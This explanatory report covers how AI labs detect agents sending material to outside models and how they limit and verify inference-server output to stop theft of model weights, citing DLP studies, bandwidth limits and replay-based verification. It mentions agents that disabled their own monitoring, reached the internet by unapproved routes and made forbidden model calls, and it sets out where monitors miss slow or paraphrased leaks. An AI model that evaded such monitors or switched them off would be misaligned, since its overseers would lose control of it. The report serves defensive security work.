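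The classifiers in *Whisper Leak* and in the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues were tested only on traffic from language models, where they were used to identify the topic, the model or the task. A lab's security team first needs to distinguish connections that carry a model's reply from package downloads, log uploads and everything else on the network. Canale and Soulis suggest the streaming pattern as a feature for a future detector but have not tested one. Such a detector would also need regular retraining. Pouryousef and colleagues could tell apart two models built on the same base, which suggests that a fingerprint may change whenever a provider updates its model.

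Providers are making these patterns harder to read. Microsoft's research announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says the company worked with several vendors to reduce the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each streamed piece, as the network company Cloudflare did after an earlier study. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered the classifier's score, which summarises precision across all detection rates, from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups also helps, and groups of five removed most of the risk for the majority of models tested. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reprints the abstract of another study that proposed both measures.

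Padding protects users from eavesdroppers, but it also hides information from a lab's security team if the team monitors encrypted traffic without decrypting it. It is unclear how much this hinders the team in recognising a model call, because the published measurements concern the topic of a conversation. Padding may hide the topic quite well and still leave the steady rhythm of a streamed reply visible, since it changes the sizes of the pieces but not their timing. Padding doesn't hinder a lab that decrypts traffic at its proxy, because the lab can read the reply and ignore the padding.

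### The provider's own records

The company that runs the outside model has the most specific evidence. It knows which account made a request and when, and it may have kept the text. But it cannot tell whether the request was sanctioned, so somebody else usually has to notice the problem first.

Microsoft's incident responders found the SesameOp malware while investigating an intrusion that had gone on for several months. They found it by searching for developer tools that had loaded unusual libraries, and its traffic to OpenAI played no reported part in the discovery. Microsoft then shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified the access key and the account behind it and disabled both.

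Google could disable the assets associated with PromptFlux, experimental malware that used a built-in key to request code from Gemini, because Gemini is Google's own model. It had less control over PromptSteal, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that PromptSteal sent its requests to Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, hosted by Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the Ukrainian government discovered PromptSteal first, and Google's threat analysts were closely watching its reliance on an open model. When a model's weights are public, the useful records belong to whichever company hosts it, and there may be many hosts.

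A lab that suspects an unsanctioned call would need to give the provider something to search for, such as the key used, or the exact time of the request and the network address it came from. If the agent used the lab's own account, the lab should be able to get the records as a customer and compare them with its gateway's log. Any request that appears only in the provider's records bypassed the gateway. If the agent used someone else's account, the provider may be unwilling to disclose much about that customer, particularly to a competitor. Agreeing on a contact and a procedure before an incident would probably help. Providers may see more of these enquiries, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were increasingly building AI into their operations in late 2025.

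### Labs that buy and sell model access

At most companies, a server that suddenly contacts a model provider is unusual enough to investigate. At an AI lab, there are many innocent explanations, including approved model comparisons, grading, and engineers' coding assistants. If the lab sells access to its own models, its network also constantly carries streamed replies to customers. Direction helps distinguish these from an outside model's replies to an agent, because replies to customers leave the network and replies to the agent enter it, but a tool that examines only the size and timing of traffic could confuse the two.

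Malware has already used approved software in this way. Help Net Security reported that QuietVault, another program in Google's findings, steals credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more. If such a tool contacted its usual provider with its usual key, the address, key and format would all match what a defender expected. An agent that used an approved assistant for a forbidden purpose would be equally hard to spot.

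A lab can make unsanctioned calls easier to spot by recording which outside models each job may call and through which account. A request from a training run with no such entry is then suspicious, even if a neighbouring evaluation contacts the same provider every minute. This works only if researchers keep the entries current and the logs tie each connection to a job, which a shared proxy may not do unless it is designed to. If a job does have permission, the lab has to judge its calls by what the agent sends.

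## Inspecting content for confidential material

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects what people and programs send, and flags or blocks confidential material. A standard definition, quoted in ERNW's *Newsletter 29* (2009), covers stored files (data at rest), network traffic (data in motion) and whatever someone is working on (data in use). DLP works best on material with a fixed form, such as card numbers and standard documents. An agent's request to an outside model has no fixed form, so how well DLP catches confidential material in it depends heavily on the detection method.

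### Patterns and registers

The simplest method is to search for strings that match a fixed pattern, such as access keys that begin with a provider's prefix. Many tools also measure how random a string looks, because keys look more random than words. These checks take a fraction of a millisecond.

The accuracy of credential scanners depends heavily on their rules. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) compared nine scanners on 198 keys, passwords and related values from one organisation's web applications. TruffleHog found 71 of them and raised 8 false alarms, while SecretFinder found 63 and raised 1,402. Gorijala's own scanner did best, finding 158 with 24 false alarms, but Gorijala had developed it knowing which kinds of credential the organisation used. With six extra rules for those kinds, the strongest of four other scanners did about as well as Gorijala's on the unencrypted values. A lab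 would likewise have to write rules for its own internal key formats.

Uber has tried pattern matching on coding agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that searched the agents' logs on employees' laptops and found hundreds of credentials that had already left the company's network. Uber then added a check that scans each prompt before the coding tool sends it. The check flagged 212 suspected credentials, and 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. The paper gives no detection rate, so the number of credentials the check missed is unknown.

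Pattern matching is nearly useless for detecting confidential material that has no standard format. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested 48 patterns on 1,000 synthetic documents. The patterns correctly classified 84% of the documents containing credentials but none of the 100 in the confidential category, which includes military orders and internal papers. An unreleased training method would probably be just as hard to detect this way.

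Exact matching compares outgoing text with a register of specific confidential values. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a register that can hold up to 100 million rows and be updated daily. A lab could register every access key it has issued, along with the names of internal servers and unreleased models. A match on a key is almost always worth investigating, but a match on a project name is weaker evidence because people also mention projects in harmless messages. According to *SafeGPT* (2026), conventional data loss prevention products raise many false alarms on prompts and cannot distinguish a proprietary reference from a harmless mention.

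### Fingerprinting fragments of code

Registering a whole codebase requires storing fragments of it rather than individual values. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) describes a method in which software indexes fragments of an organisation's confidential documents, then breaks up each outgoing document in the same way and looks for matches.

Suppose a lab has registered this short piece of code:

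```
for layer in model:
    rate = base / depth
    layer.update(rate)
```

The software removes the punctuation and spacing, which leaves ten words. It then takes every run of three words, which gives eight overlapping fragments. A hash function converts each fragment into a number. The same fragment always gives the same number, but it is hard to recover the text from the number, so the register need not hold another readable copy of the code.

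Suppose an agent changes `update` to `adjust` in a copy of the loop, then sends it to an outside model and asks why the loop fails.

| Registered fragment | Found in the message? |
|---|---|
| for layer in | Yes |
| layer in model | Yes |
| in model rate | Yes |
| model rate base | Yes |
| rate base depth | Yes |
| base depth layer | Yes |
| depth layer update | No |
| layer update rate | No |

The score is the share of registered fragments that appear in the message:

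6 ÷ 8 = 75%.

If a message is a 75% match for a fingerprinted document, for example, the software flags it at a threshold of 70% but lets it through at 80%. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* gives example thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90% for low, medium and high confidence, and advises raising them if there are too many false alarms and lowering them if the software misses too much.

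The score depends on the size of the registered document but not on the agent's question, because the calculation counts only registered fragments. Three lines copied from a file of 3,000 would score about 0.1%, so a lab should register code in small pieces or count matching fragments instead of calculating a percentage. Real systems also use longer fragments than this example, since "for layer in" could appear in anyone's machine-learning code.

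Storing every fragment of a large codebase would take a lot of space. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, solved this by keeping only the smallest number in each window of *w* consecutive fragments. If each fragment is *k* units long, the method is certain to detect any shared passage of at least

*w* + *k* − 1

units. With three-word fragments and a window of four, that is six words. On random data, the software would store about 2 ÷ (*w* + 1) of the fragments, or 40% here. The method underlies MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in programming assignments, where its developers found essentially no false positives.

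Commercial versions can be much more limited. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a feature for standard forms, such as a patent template, with a limit of about 100 fingerprints per customer. The feature does not work on files that are larger than 4 MB, password-protected or made up only of images. *OneShield* (2025) presents a tool closer to what a lab would need, which checks text for verbatim or nearly verbatim reuse of a protected collection. Its developers have used it to keep clients' confidential material out of synthetic data.

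Fragment matching still works after small edits. Schleimer and colleagues note that software can replace every variable name with the same symbol before matching, so renaming makes no difference. Matching fails when the wording or structure changes more thoroughly, and agents routinely make such changes. An agent may describe a loop in English or write a shorter version that produces the same error, simply because that makes its question to the external model clearer.

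### Classifiers and language models

A trained classifier can recognise confidential material that has been reworded, because it learns from examples instead of matching particular strings. Developers often report high scores on their own test data. *A Learning oriented DLP System based on Classification Model* (2023) reported a detection rate of 95.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.5% for a classifier that labelled documents restricted, internal or unrestricted.

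More recent systems use a language model for this. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a 106-line policy in plain English that defines what is sensitive and gives 12 examples. A model reads the policy and each prompt, then decides whether to allow the prompt, block it or send it for review. In a test on 927 prompts, it stopped 96.5% of the sensitive ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. These rates are close to those of the 2023 classifier, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The main practical advantage is that a security team can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining anything.

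With the same policy, three other models stopped between 64.1% and 89.7% of the sensitive prompts. (The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 86.4% for all four models, which contradicts its own results.) The policy mattered even more than the choice of model. With only a one-line instruction, the best model stopped 60.1%. In the full dataset, more than a quarter of the sensitive prompts were attempts to manipulate the classifier rather than leaks, so the headline figure does not measure confidentiality alone.

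Dobrovolskyi instead trained a model for the task. It classified 95.0% of the 1,000 synthetic documents correctly, compared with 75.4–79.9% for four commercial models that received only instructions. The commercial models caught nearly all the credentials but also flagged 22–63% of the safe documents, while the trained model flagged 2%. On 500 documents from public datasets, the trained model's lead over the best commercial model tested shrank to about seven percentage points. Dobrovolskyi built both the system and the benchmark. The commercial models also date from 2025, so a current model might do considerably better.

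In *PrivacyBench* (2025), too, the models differed mainly in their false alarms. All of them detected nearly all the secrets in 161 chat excerpts, but some also flagged excerpts that had none. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) combines two methods, using patterns to find possible secrets and a language model to reject the false ones. This reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch secrets that the patterns miss.

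Independent figures are scarce, and most of the results above come from developers who tested their own systems on test sets they had built. About a decade ago, Gugelmann, Studerus and colleagues independently tested commercial products in *Can Content-Based Data Loss Prevention Solutions Prevent Data Leakage in Web Traffic?* They found that the products protected against accidental loss but that attackers could bypass them, although the same products had received very high marks elsewhere. There appears to be no public figure for how often any DLP system catches an agent sending confidential work to an outside model.

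DLP has a reasonable chance of catching an agent that pastes internal code into a question to get a better answer, because that agent behaves like a careless employee. An agent that keeps looking for another way out after a refusal behaves more like an attacker, and accuracy figures for ordinary prompts are little guide to how well DLP would catch it.

### Labels and planted markers

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file. DLP software can use the label to block the file without analysing its contents. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) points out that a tag identifies the file but does not protect the information in it. When an agent reads a labelled file and writes a question about it, the question has no label. A lab could apply the label to the whole job once the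 agent has opened the file, but after a few hours of research many jobs might carry the strictest label.

The lab can also plant a marker, a unique and meaningless item such as a false email address or an unused key, among its real files and search for it in outgoing traffic. The US government's catalogue of security controls calls this tainting (the entry is reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting*). A marker should cause very few false alarms because no legitimate message has a reason to contain it. If each file has its own marker, a match also shows which file the material came from. But an agent that copies only the useful part of a file may leave the marker behind.

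Some researchers have tried to make markers that survive rewriting. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes 12 pairs of true facts from a document and selects one fact from each pair. It hides an instruction in the document for any model that reads it to mention the selected facts. A detector checks whether a later text contains more of the selected facts than of the alternatives. The marker is meant to survive paraphrase because it depends on which facts a text mentions, not on its exact words.

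Zhang and colleagues tested this on reviews of research papers, which are long and summarise their source. A short question about a bug has much less room for a dozen facts. The method also relies on a model obeying an instruction hidden in a document, which labs train their agents not to do.

### On the machine, in the network and at the cloud service

Software on the machine can read content before it is encrypted and can often tell which program and file it came from. Uber's prompt check works this way, as an add-on to two coding tools. Uber also searches logs once an hour, so that search may find a leaked credential well after the leak. Inspection on the machine misses tools it does not support and machines without it installed. The agent could also tamper with it, which is a concern because two OpenAI agents have switched off or weakened their own monitoring.

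Inspection in the network covers every machine behind it and is harder for an agent to tamper with, but it needs decrypted traffic and misses anything sent by another route. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention* says the company's product scans the full body of web requests, including uploaded files and chat messages. It does not scan other kinds of traffic or connections that an administrator has exempted. A similar tool would have missed the OpenAI agent that reached a chatbot through the name-lookup service.

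A model gateway is a good place to inspect permitted calls because it already receives them in readable form. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a payments company. The gateway uses patterns and a specially trained model to check prompts inside the company's own systems before sending any text to a provider. Depending on the use, it can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and then restore the originals in the reply. According to the paper, this reduces exposure but does not guarantee that no sensitive text gets out. Li and colleagues chose software on the machine instead, partly because a gateway receives less of the context that explains why an agent did something.

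Inspection at the cloud service happens after the data has arrived. Microsoft's DLP rules, for example, can cover a company's email, shared files and Teams messages. This helps find confidential files in the wrong folder, but it works only for accounts the lab administers, so it can't inspect data sent to a stranger's account at a model provider.

### Weight files and outsourced tasks

Weight files are fairly easy to recognise because they have known names and formats, and a lab can keep a register of hashes to distinguish its unreleased models from the public ones that researchers download. Document scanners are still poorly suited to inspecting them. A one-terabyte file is 250,000 times larger than Microsoft's 4 MB limit, and it contains numbers, which a classifier trained on text cannot interpret. A scan for weight files also won't find data hidden in a model's ordinary output.

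Controlling who can read and copy model weights is more effective than scanning for them, because the files sit in only a few places. An agent that cannot read the weights cannot send them, even if a scanner would have missed the file. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its protections for model weights included requiring two people to authorise access and allowing only approved software to run on company machines.

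Outsourced tasks are much harder to detect, because the material is ordinary prose or code that the agent needs to do its job. Confidentiality also doesn't always determine whether a call is allowed. The PostTrainBench agent's forbidden requests need not have contained anything secret, so a perfect DLP system could have let them through. Conversely, an approved call to a competitor's model may contain confidential code that the lab has agreed to share. The software therefore has to check the text against rules for what each job may send and to whom.

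Encryption, conversion to another form, paraphrase and splitting material across several messages weaken content inspection. A lab can inspect text on the machine or at the gateway before it is encrypted, and block whatever the inspector cannot read. PolicyGuard similarly blocks a prompt if the classifier takes too long or gives an unusable answer. Adding up matches over a whole job helps against splitting. These measures do little against paraphrase, since even a good classifier may not recognise a research idea in a few rewritten sentences.

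To prevent an agent from sending paraphrased confidential material to an external model, the lab has to limit what the agent can read. An agent repairing a testing system, for example, probably doesn't need the training code or last month's experimental results. Narrow access is harder to arrange for open-ended research, where it's unclear at the start which files will matter.

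## Limiting and checking output from servers that hold model weights

A lab can keep its model weights away from most agents, but its inference servers, which run the trained model to produce output, need a complete copy. These servers also send out text all day, so an attacker who took over one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

Blocking outbound traffic by default does not solve this problem, because the servers still have to send answers to whoever asked for them. A lab can instead limit how much data the servers send and check that the text is what the model should have written. Both defences rely on weights being far larger than text answers.

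### How long a leak would take

The time needed to leak a model is

T = S / (B × f),

where S is the size of the weights, B is the permitted outbound rate, and f is the share of the output that can carry hidden data without anyone noticing.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a forum post about research on such limits, estimates that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB and that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. If all of that output could carry stolen data, the leak would take

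1 TB / (1 TB per day × 1) = 1 day.

If only 0.5% of it could, the leak would take

1 TB / (1 TB per day × 0.005) = 200 days.

These sizes are rough. The figure for OpenAI is a guess scaled up from OpenRouter's traffic. A commenter on the post suggested 1–10 TB for the weights and the same range for one data centre's daily output. With those ranges, the one-day result could range from about two and a half hours to ten days.

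A leak at f = 1 is also a worst case, since every customer would receive stolen data instead of an answer and some would complain. The worst case is still worth calculating because it does not depend on the attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind the post, notes that nobody can steal more than 10 GB from a data centre if only 10 GB leaves it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) classifies leaks by speed. A fast leak ends before people can intervene, for example because many servers leak at once. An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, which gives an incident team a chance to find and stop it. A slow leak lasts months or years, and by the end the stolen model may be too outdated to be worth much. Limiting bandwidth can turn a fast leak into an intermediate one, and checking the output text can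 turn an intermediate leak into a slow one.

Both measures are meant to give people time to respond, and they may need a lot of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in twelve days after they first reached the internet in July 2026. If a leak of model weights had begun when the agents first got online, it would have been complete by then if it took one day, but only 6% complete if it took 200 days.

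### From a forum post to Anthropic's servers

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, made a detailed case for bandwidth limits, though the general idea was already familiar to people working on the problem. Greenblatt asked whether a lab could serve all its customers while sending out less data over a model's lifetime than the weights contain. If so, an attacker who controlled every inference server still could not get a full copy out through the network.

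The answer depends on how much text a lab's best model writes. Greenblatt argued that the number of tokens it generates would probably be within a few orders of magnitude of its number of weights, and might be about the same. A lab that expected to generate far more text than that would usually do better to spend more on training a better model.

The post illustrates this with GPT-6, then hypothetical, and assumes that its weights take up 10¹⁴ bytes. Suppose that the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for everyone on Earth:

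8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁵ tokens = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

If the lab could compress this text to 0.1 bits per token, all the books together would take up 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would take up as much space as the weights. Small experiments reported in the post got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without extra measures.

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out every theft that did not involve physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. The post also suggests reducing outbound traffic by keeping rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning inside the data centre. Much of the lab's own research could stay there too if researchers worked on machines next to the inference servers. Keeping this traffic inside would matter more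 today, because a lab's own agents may be among the heaviest users of its models.

The post acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the servers could use the model there without stealing it, and that somebody could carry a copy out of the building. One commenter worried that a popular model would have so many users that even a tiny leak in each conversation would add up. Greenblatt replied that total output, over all users, should still be comparable to the size of the weights.

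*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed checking the content of outgoing text as well as its volume. A small model reads the text and flags passages to which it assigns low probability, since raw weights written out as text look nothing like English. The lab can tolerate many false alarms if it limits the volume of flagged text instead of blocking it. At 100 MB of flagged text a day, sending out 2 TB of weights would take 20,000 days. Rinberg and colleagues later described such filters as a cheap first defence that leaves a substantial gap, because text can look natural and still carry hidden data.

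Anthropic adopted bandwidth limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures, but does not say how low they were. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights without detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

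To set a limit on outbound data, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which immediately improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. This inventory may be the easiest part of Anthropic's work for other labs to adopt, since they can make one before they know how low a limit they can tolerate.

The limits were among more than 100 security controls at Anthropic. Under the two-person rule for access to the weights, an employee must also log in with a physical security key and give a reason. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, set up decoy systems to attract intruders, and logged security events centrally with automatic alerts. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Companies that host its models must have equivalent controls.

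### Who the protections are meant to stop

The ASL-3 standard aims to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It excludes government programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

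An outside critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, and the critic argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get physical access to a server and extract the weights. The critic put the chance that any of them would attempt this within a year at about 6%, but objected that Anthropic had promised in the policy to protect against corporate espionage, without an exception for unlikely cases.

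A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to cloud partners without exception, and declined to discuss specific partnerships. Another employee said the policy's exclusion for insiders put the scenario out of scope. The critic answered that hardly anyone would take "insiders" to include another company's executives. That employee then clarified that partner staff who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights are within scope, said Anthropic was well protected against them as far as they knew, and offered to push for clearer wording in the next version.

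Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic has not published its arrangements with its partners. But the critic is right that bandwidth limits don't stop somebody who can copy data directly from the hardware.

The standard's categories describe people and organisations, and it is unclear where an AI agent would fit. An agent that maintains the software on inference servers has access to systems that process the weights. A human employee with that access would be a sophisticated insider, whom the standard does not cover.

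### Making the text smaller and the weights harder to steal

A lab's output limit has to leave room for what its customers need, but the lab can set it lower if it compresses text before sending it. The method in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* uses a language model to predict each next token, so predictable text takes up very little space. A second copy of the model restores the text exactly. That copy sits outside the restricted area, so the model must be one whose theft would do little harm.

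On real chatbot conversations, a standard model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects compressed it to 9%. If B falls from 1 TB to 0.09 TB a day, the worst-case leak time rises from one day to about 11 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further by having a small model outside the restricted area draft an answer, then improve it by asking the large model yes-or-no questions, each answered with a single bit. With ten questions, the small model closed 23–72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. The method still fails on many test questions, so it is not ready for production.

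Attackers can use compression too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that they could compress weights much further than is usual for running a model. This shortens the time needed to leak the weights and makes an output limit less effective.

The same paper tests several ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Further training made a small model's weights less regular, but only 3–10% harder to compress. A second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could partly undo the rearrangement, although reconstructing a whole model seemed much harder than reconstructing one layer.

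They had better results with a forensic watermark, a hidden record of which server held a copy and when. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single processor, and the researchers could still read the full record after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Investigators could use a watermark to identify which server to examine after a theft, but it does not prevent the theft.

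Brown and colleagues also recommend measures outside the model:

- Strict upload limits, as Greenblatt proposed.
- Limits on transfers inside the data centre. By the paper's estimates, one generated image a day takes up fifty times as much data as ten pages of text. If the text model's servers are separate from the systems that deliver images and sound, they can keep a text-sized limit.
- Monitoring for unusual activity. An inference server does one predictable job, so odd traffic should stand out, although normal swings in load can hide some of it.
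- Hardware that runs only software with a valid cryptographic signature.

### Replaying what the model wrote

A bandwidth limit reduces B in the formula. Inference verification reduces f by re-running some of a model's recorded prompts on trusted hardware and checking that the recorded outputs are what the model should have produced.

This is possible because a language model's random choices can, in principle, be reproduced. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence, so anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should get the same answer.

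Suppose a model has written "The sky is" and has three options for the next word. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 between them:

| Next word | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 60% | 0 to 0.6 |
| grey | 30% | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| clear | 10% | 0.9 to 1 |

If the seed gives 0.35, the next word should be "blue". If the recorded answer has "clear" instead, something has probably gone wrong.

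The replay won't always match, even on an uncompromised server. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order may depend on how many requests the server is handling. If the seed gives 0.599, a tiny change in the probabilities could turn "blue" into "grey". The verifier has to tolerate such near misses, and an attacker could try to hide data among them.

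Rinberg and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The lab logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of these records. Nobody else can predict or influence the choice.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each recorded prompt and answer to get the probabilities at every position.
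4. It applies the recorded seed and gives each token a score, which estimates how likely an honest server was to choose that token, allowing for rounding.
5. It flags any token that scores below a threshold. The lab sets the threshold using traffic that it knows to be harmless.

The third step takes fairly little compute because the model processes the whole answer at once instead of generating it token by token. For short texts, this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but for a model as large as Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

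The score was not perfectly calibrated. For one model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, which checks whether a low-scoring token was among the model's most probable choices (the top eight in their main results). They label the token suspicious if it was and dangerous if it was not.

### How much could still get through

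Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess what an attacker would do. They calculated the most information that anyone could hide in tokens that the verifier would accept. If it accepts only one token at some position, that position can carry no hidden information. If it accepts two, the choice between them carries one bit:

log₂ 2 = 1.

A free choice from the model's whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits. Adding up the bits over all positions gives an upper limit on how much data any method, known or unknown, could hide in the choice of tokens.

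The tests covered four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, less than 0.5% of the possible information could get through. That makes f at most 0.005, the value used in the 200-day example. The method worked slightly less well with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

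The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or one token in 10,000. The abstract may be missing a percent sign, since the results plot the rate as a percentage of tokens, but the accompanying text describes the rate only as minimal. The introduction also gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which strictly means gigabits and would make the worst-case leak last eight days instead of the one day stated. A figure in the body of the paper uses 1 TB a day, which is consistent with the one-day estimate.

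At four bytes per token, 1 TB of text is 250 billion tokens. A lab that checked that much text every day would flag 25 million harmless tokens a day at the lower false-positive rate and 2.5 billion at the higher one.

Fortunately, a lab can check a small sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99.

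A sample of about 12,500 messages has the same chance of including at least 100 bad ones. At 2 KB per message, a terabyte of daily traffic contains 500 million messages, so this sample is only 0.0025% of the traffic. The verifier still has to recognise the bad messages in the sample.

The guarantee holds only if the logs are complete and nobody can alter them. The verification server must also be harder to compromise than the inference servers, which is plausible because it can run slowly and needs almost no outbound connection. The attacker must not control the seed, and every answer must correspond to a real request. The lab must also close side channels, such as the timing of replies.

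A lab would also have to adapt the method to its own software. Rinberg and colleagues tested ordinary generation, which produces one token at a time, but many services speed this up with a small model that drafts tokens for the large one to approve. Depending on the approval rule, more tokens may look acceptable, which would leave more room for hidden data.

Software bugs and misconfigured servers can also cause a token to be flagged, so a flag doesn't prove that someone is stealing weights. The lab might slow down the affected account, isolate a machine that keeps producing flags, or regenerate an answer before sending it. The check may be easier to justify as a way to find bugs, because bugs are common and a lab may never see an attempt to steal its weights this way.

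### Adding up weak evidence

A lab also needs a rule for when flagged tokens should set off an alarm. A patient attacker may leave very little evidence in any single answer, and even a server that isn't leaking anything will produce a few flagged tokens if the lab watches it for long enough. Rinberg and colleagues left this rule to whoever runs the system.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a method that combines evidence from many responses. It uses the margin of each choice, meaning how far the prescribed token was ahead of the runner-up. On honest servers, mismatches are common when two tokens are nearly tied and very rare when one is clearly ahead. Roughly 10–40% of tokens mismatched in the group with the smallest margins, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the group with the largest.

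The test asks seven yes-or-no questions about each response, each of the form "Was there a mismatch with at least this margin?" The lab first measures how often honest responses produce a yes and takes a cautious upper estimate, q. The evidence for each question starts at 1. After every response, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and λ determines how much one response counts. The test sets λ using earlier responses only.

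For example, take q = 0.1 and keep λ at 2. A yes multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a no multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server with a yes in 10% of responses, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If 30% of responses produced a yes, it would typically pass 200 after about 35 responses, even though no single response was conclusive.

The test averages the evidence from the seven questions and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the lab underestimated q, so the total chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. A test with a fixed rate of false alarms per token has no such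 limit, because false alarms accumulate as it runs.

The researchers evaluated the test on four models. For each setting, they made 1,000 streams of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 250. They simulated one attacker who did not know the seed and another who did, and had the second leak data at three rates.

| Model | Honest responses with any mismatch | Median responses before alarm, seed unknown | Streams caught, seed known (slowest to fastest leak) |
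|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0% to 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0% to 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 5.6% to 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0% at every rate |

The test caught the attacker without the seed in every stream and never raised an alarm on harmless traffic. It was much less consistent against the attacker with the seed. It almost always missed that attacker on two models, both of which have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Honest servers running these models produced more mismatches on clear-cut choices, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is responsible.

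A lab should generate the random numbers on a separate machine, so that an attacker who takes over the inference server doesn't learn the seed. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend this, and their tighter mathematical limits depend on it.

The undetected leaks were slow. They carried less than a twentieth of a bit per token, while the 0.5% limit allows

0.005 × 16 = 0.08 bits.

At that rate, copying out a whole model would still take more than 200 days under the earlier assumptions. But an access key is only a few dozen characters long, so even a very slow leak could get one out quickly.

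Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier classification as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off in 98–100% of harmless streams and never caught the attacker who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this alarm rule, however, and their upper limit on hidden information does not depend on it.

The 1% guarantee holds only if the honest responses used for calibration resemble the ones the test later monitors. The model, hardware, software and mix of prompts all have to stay the same. If customers start asking for different things, or engineers update the serving software, the lab may have to calibrate again. The lab also has to collect the calibration data while the server is known to be clean, or the test will treat an existing leak as normal.

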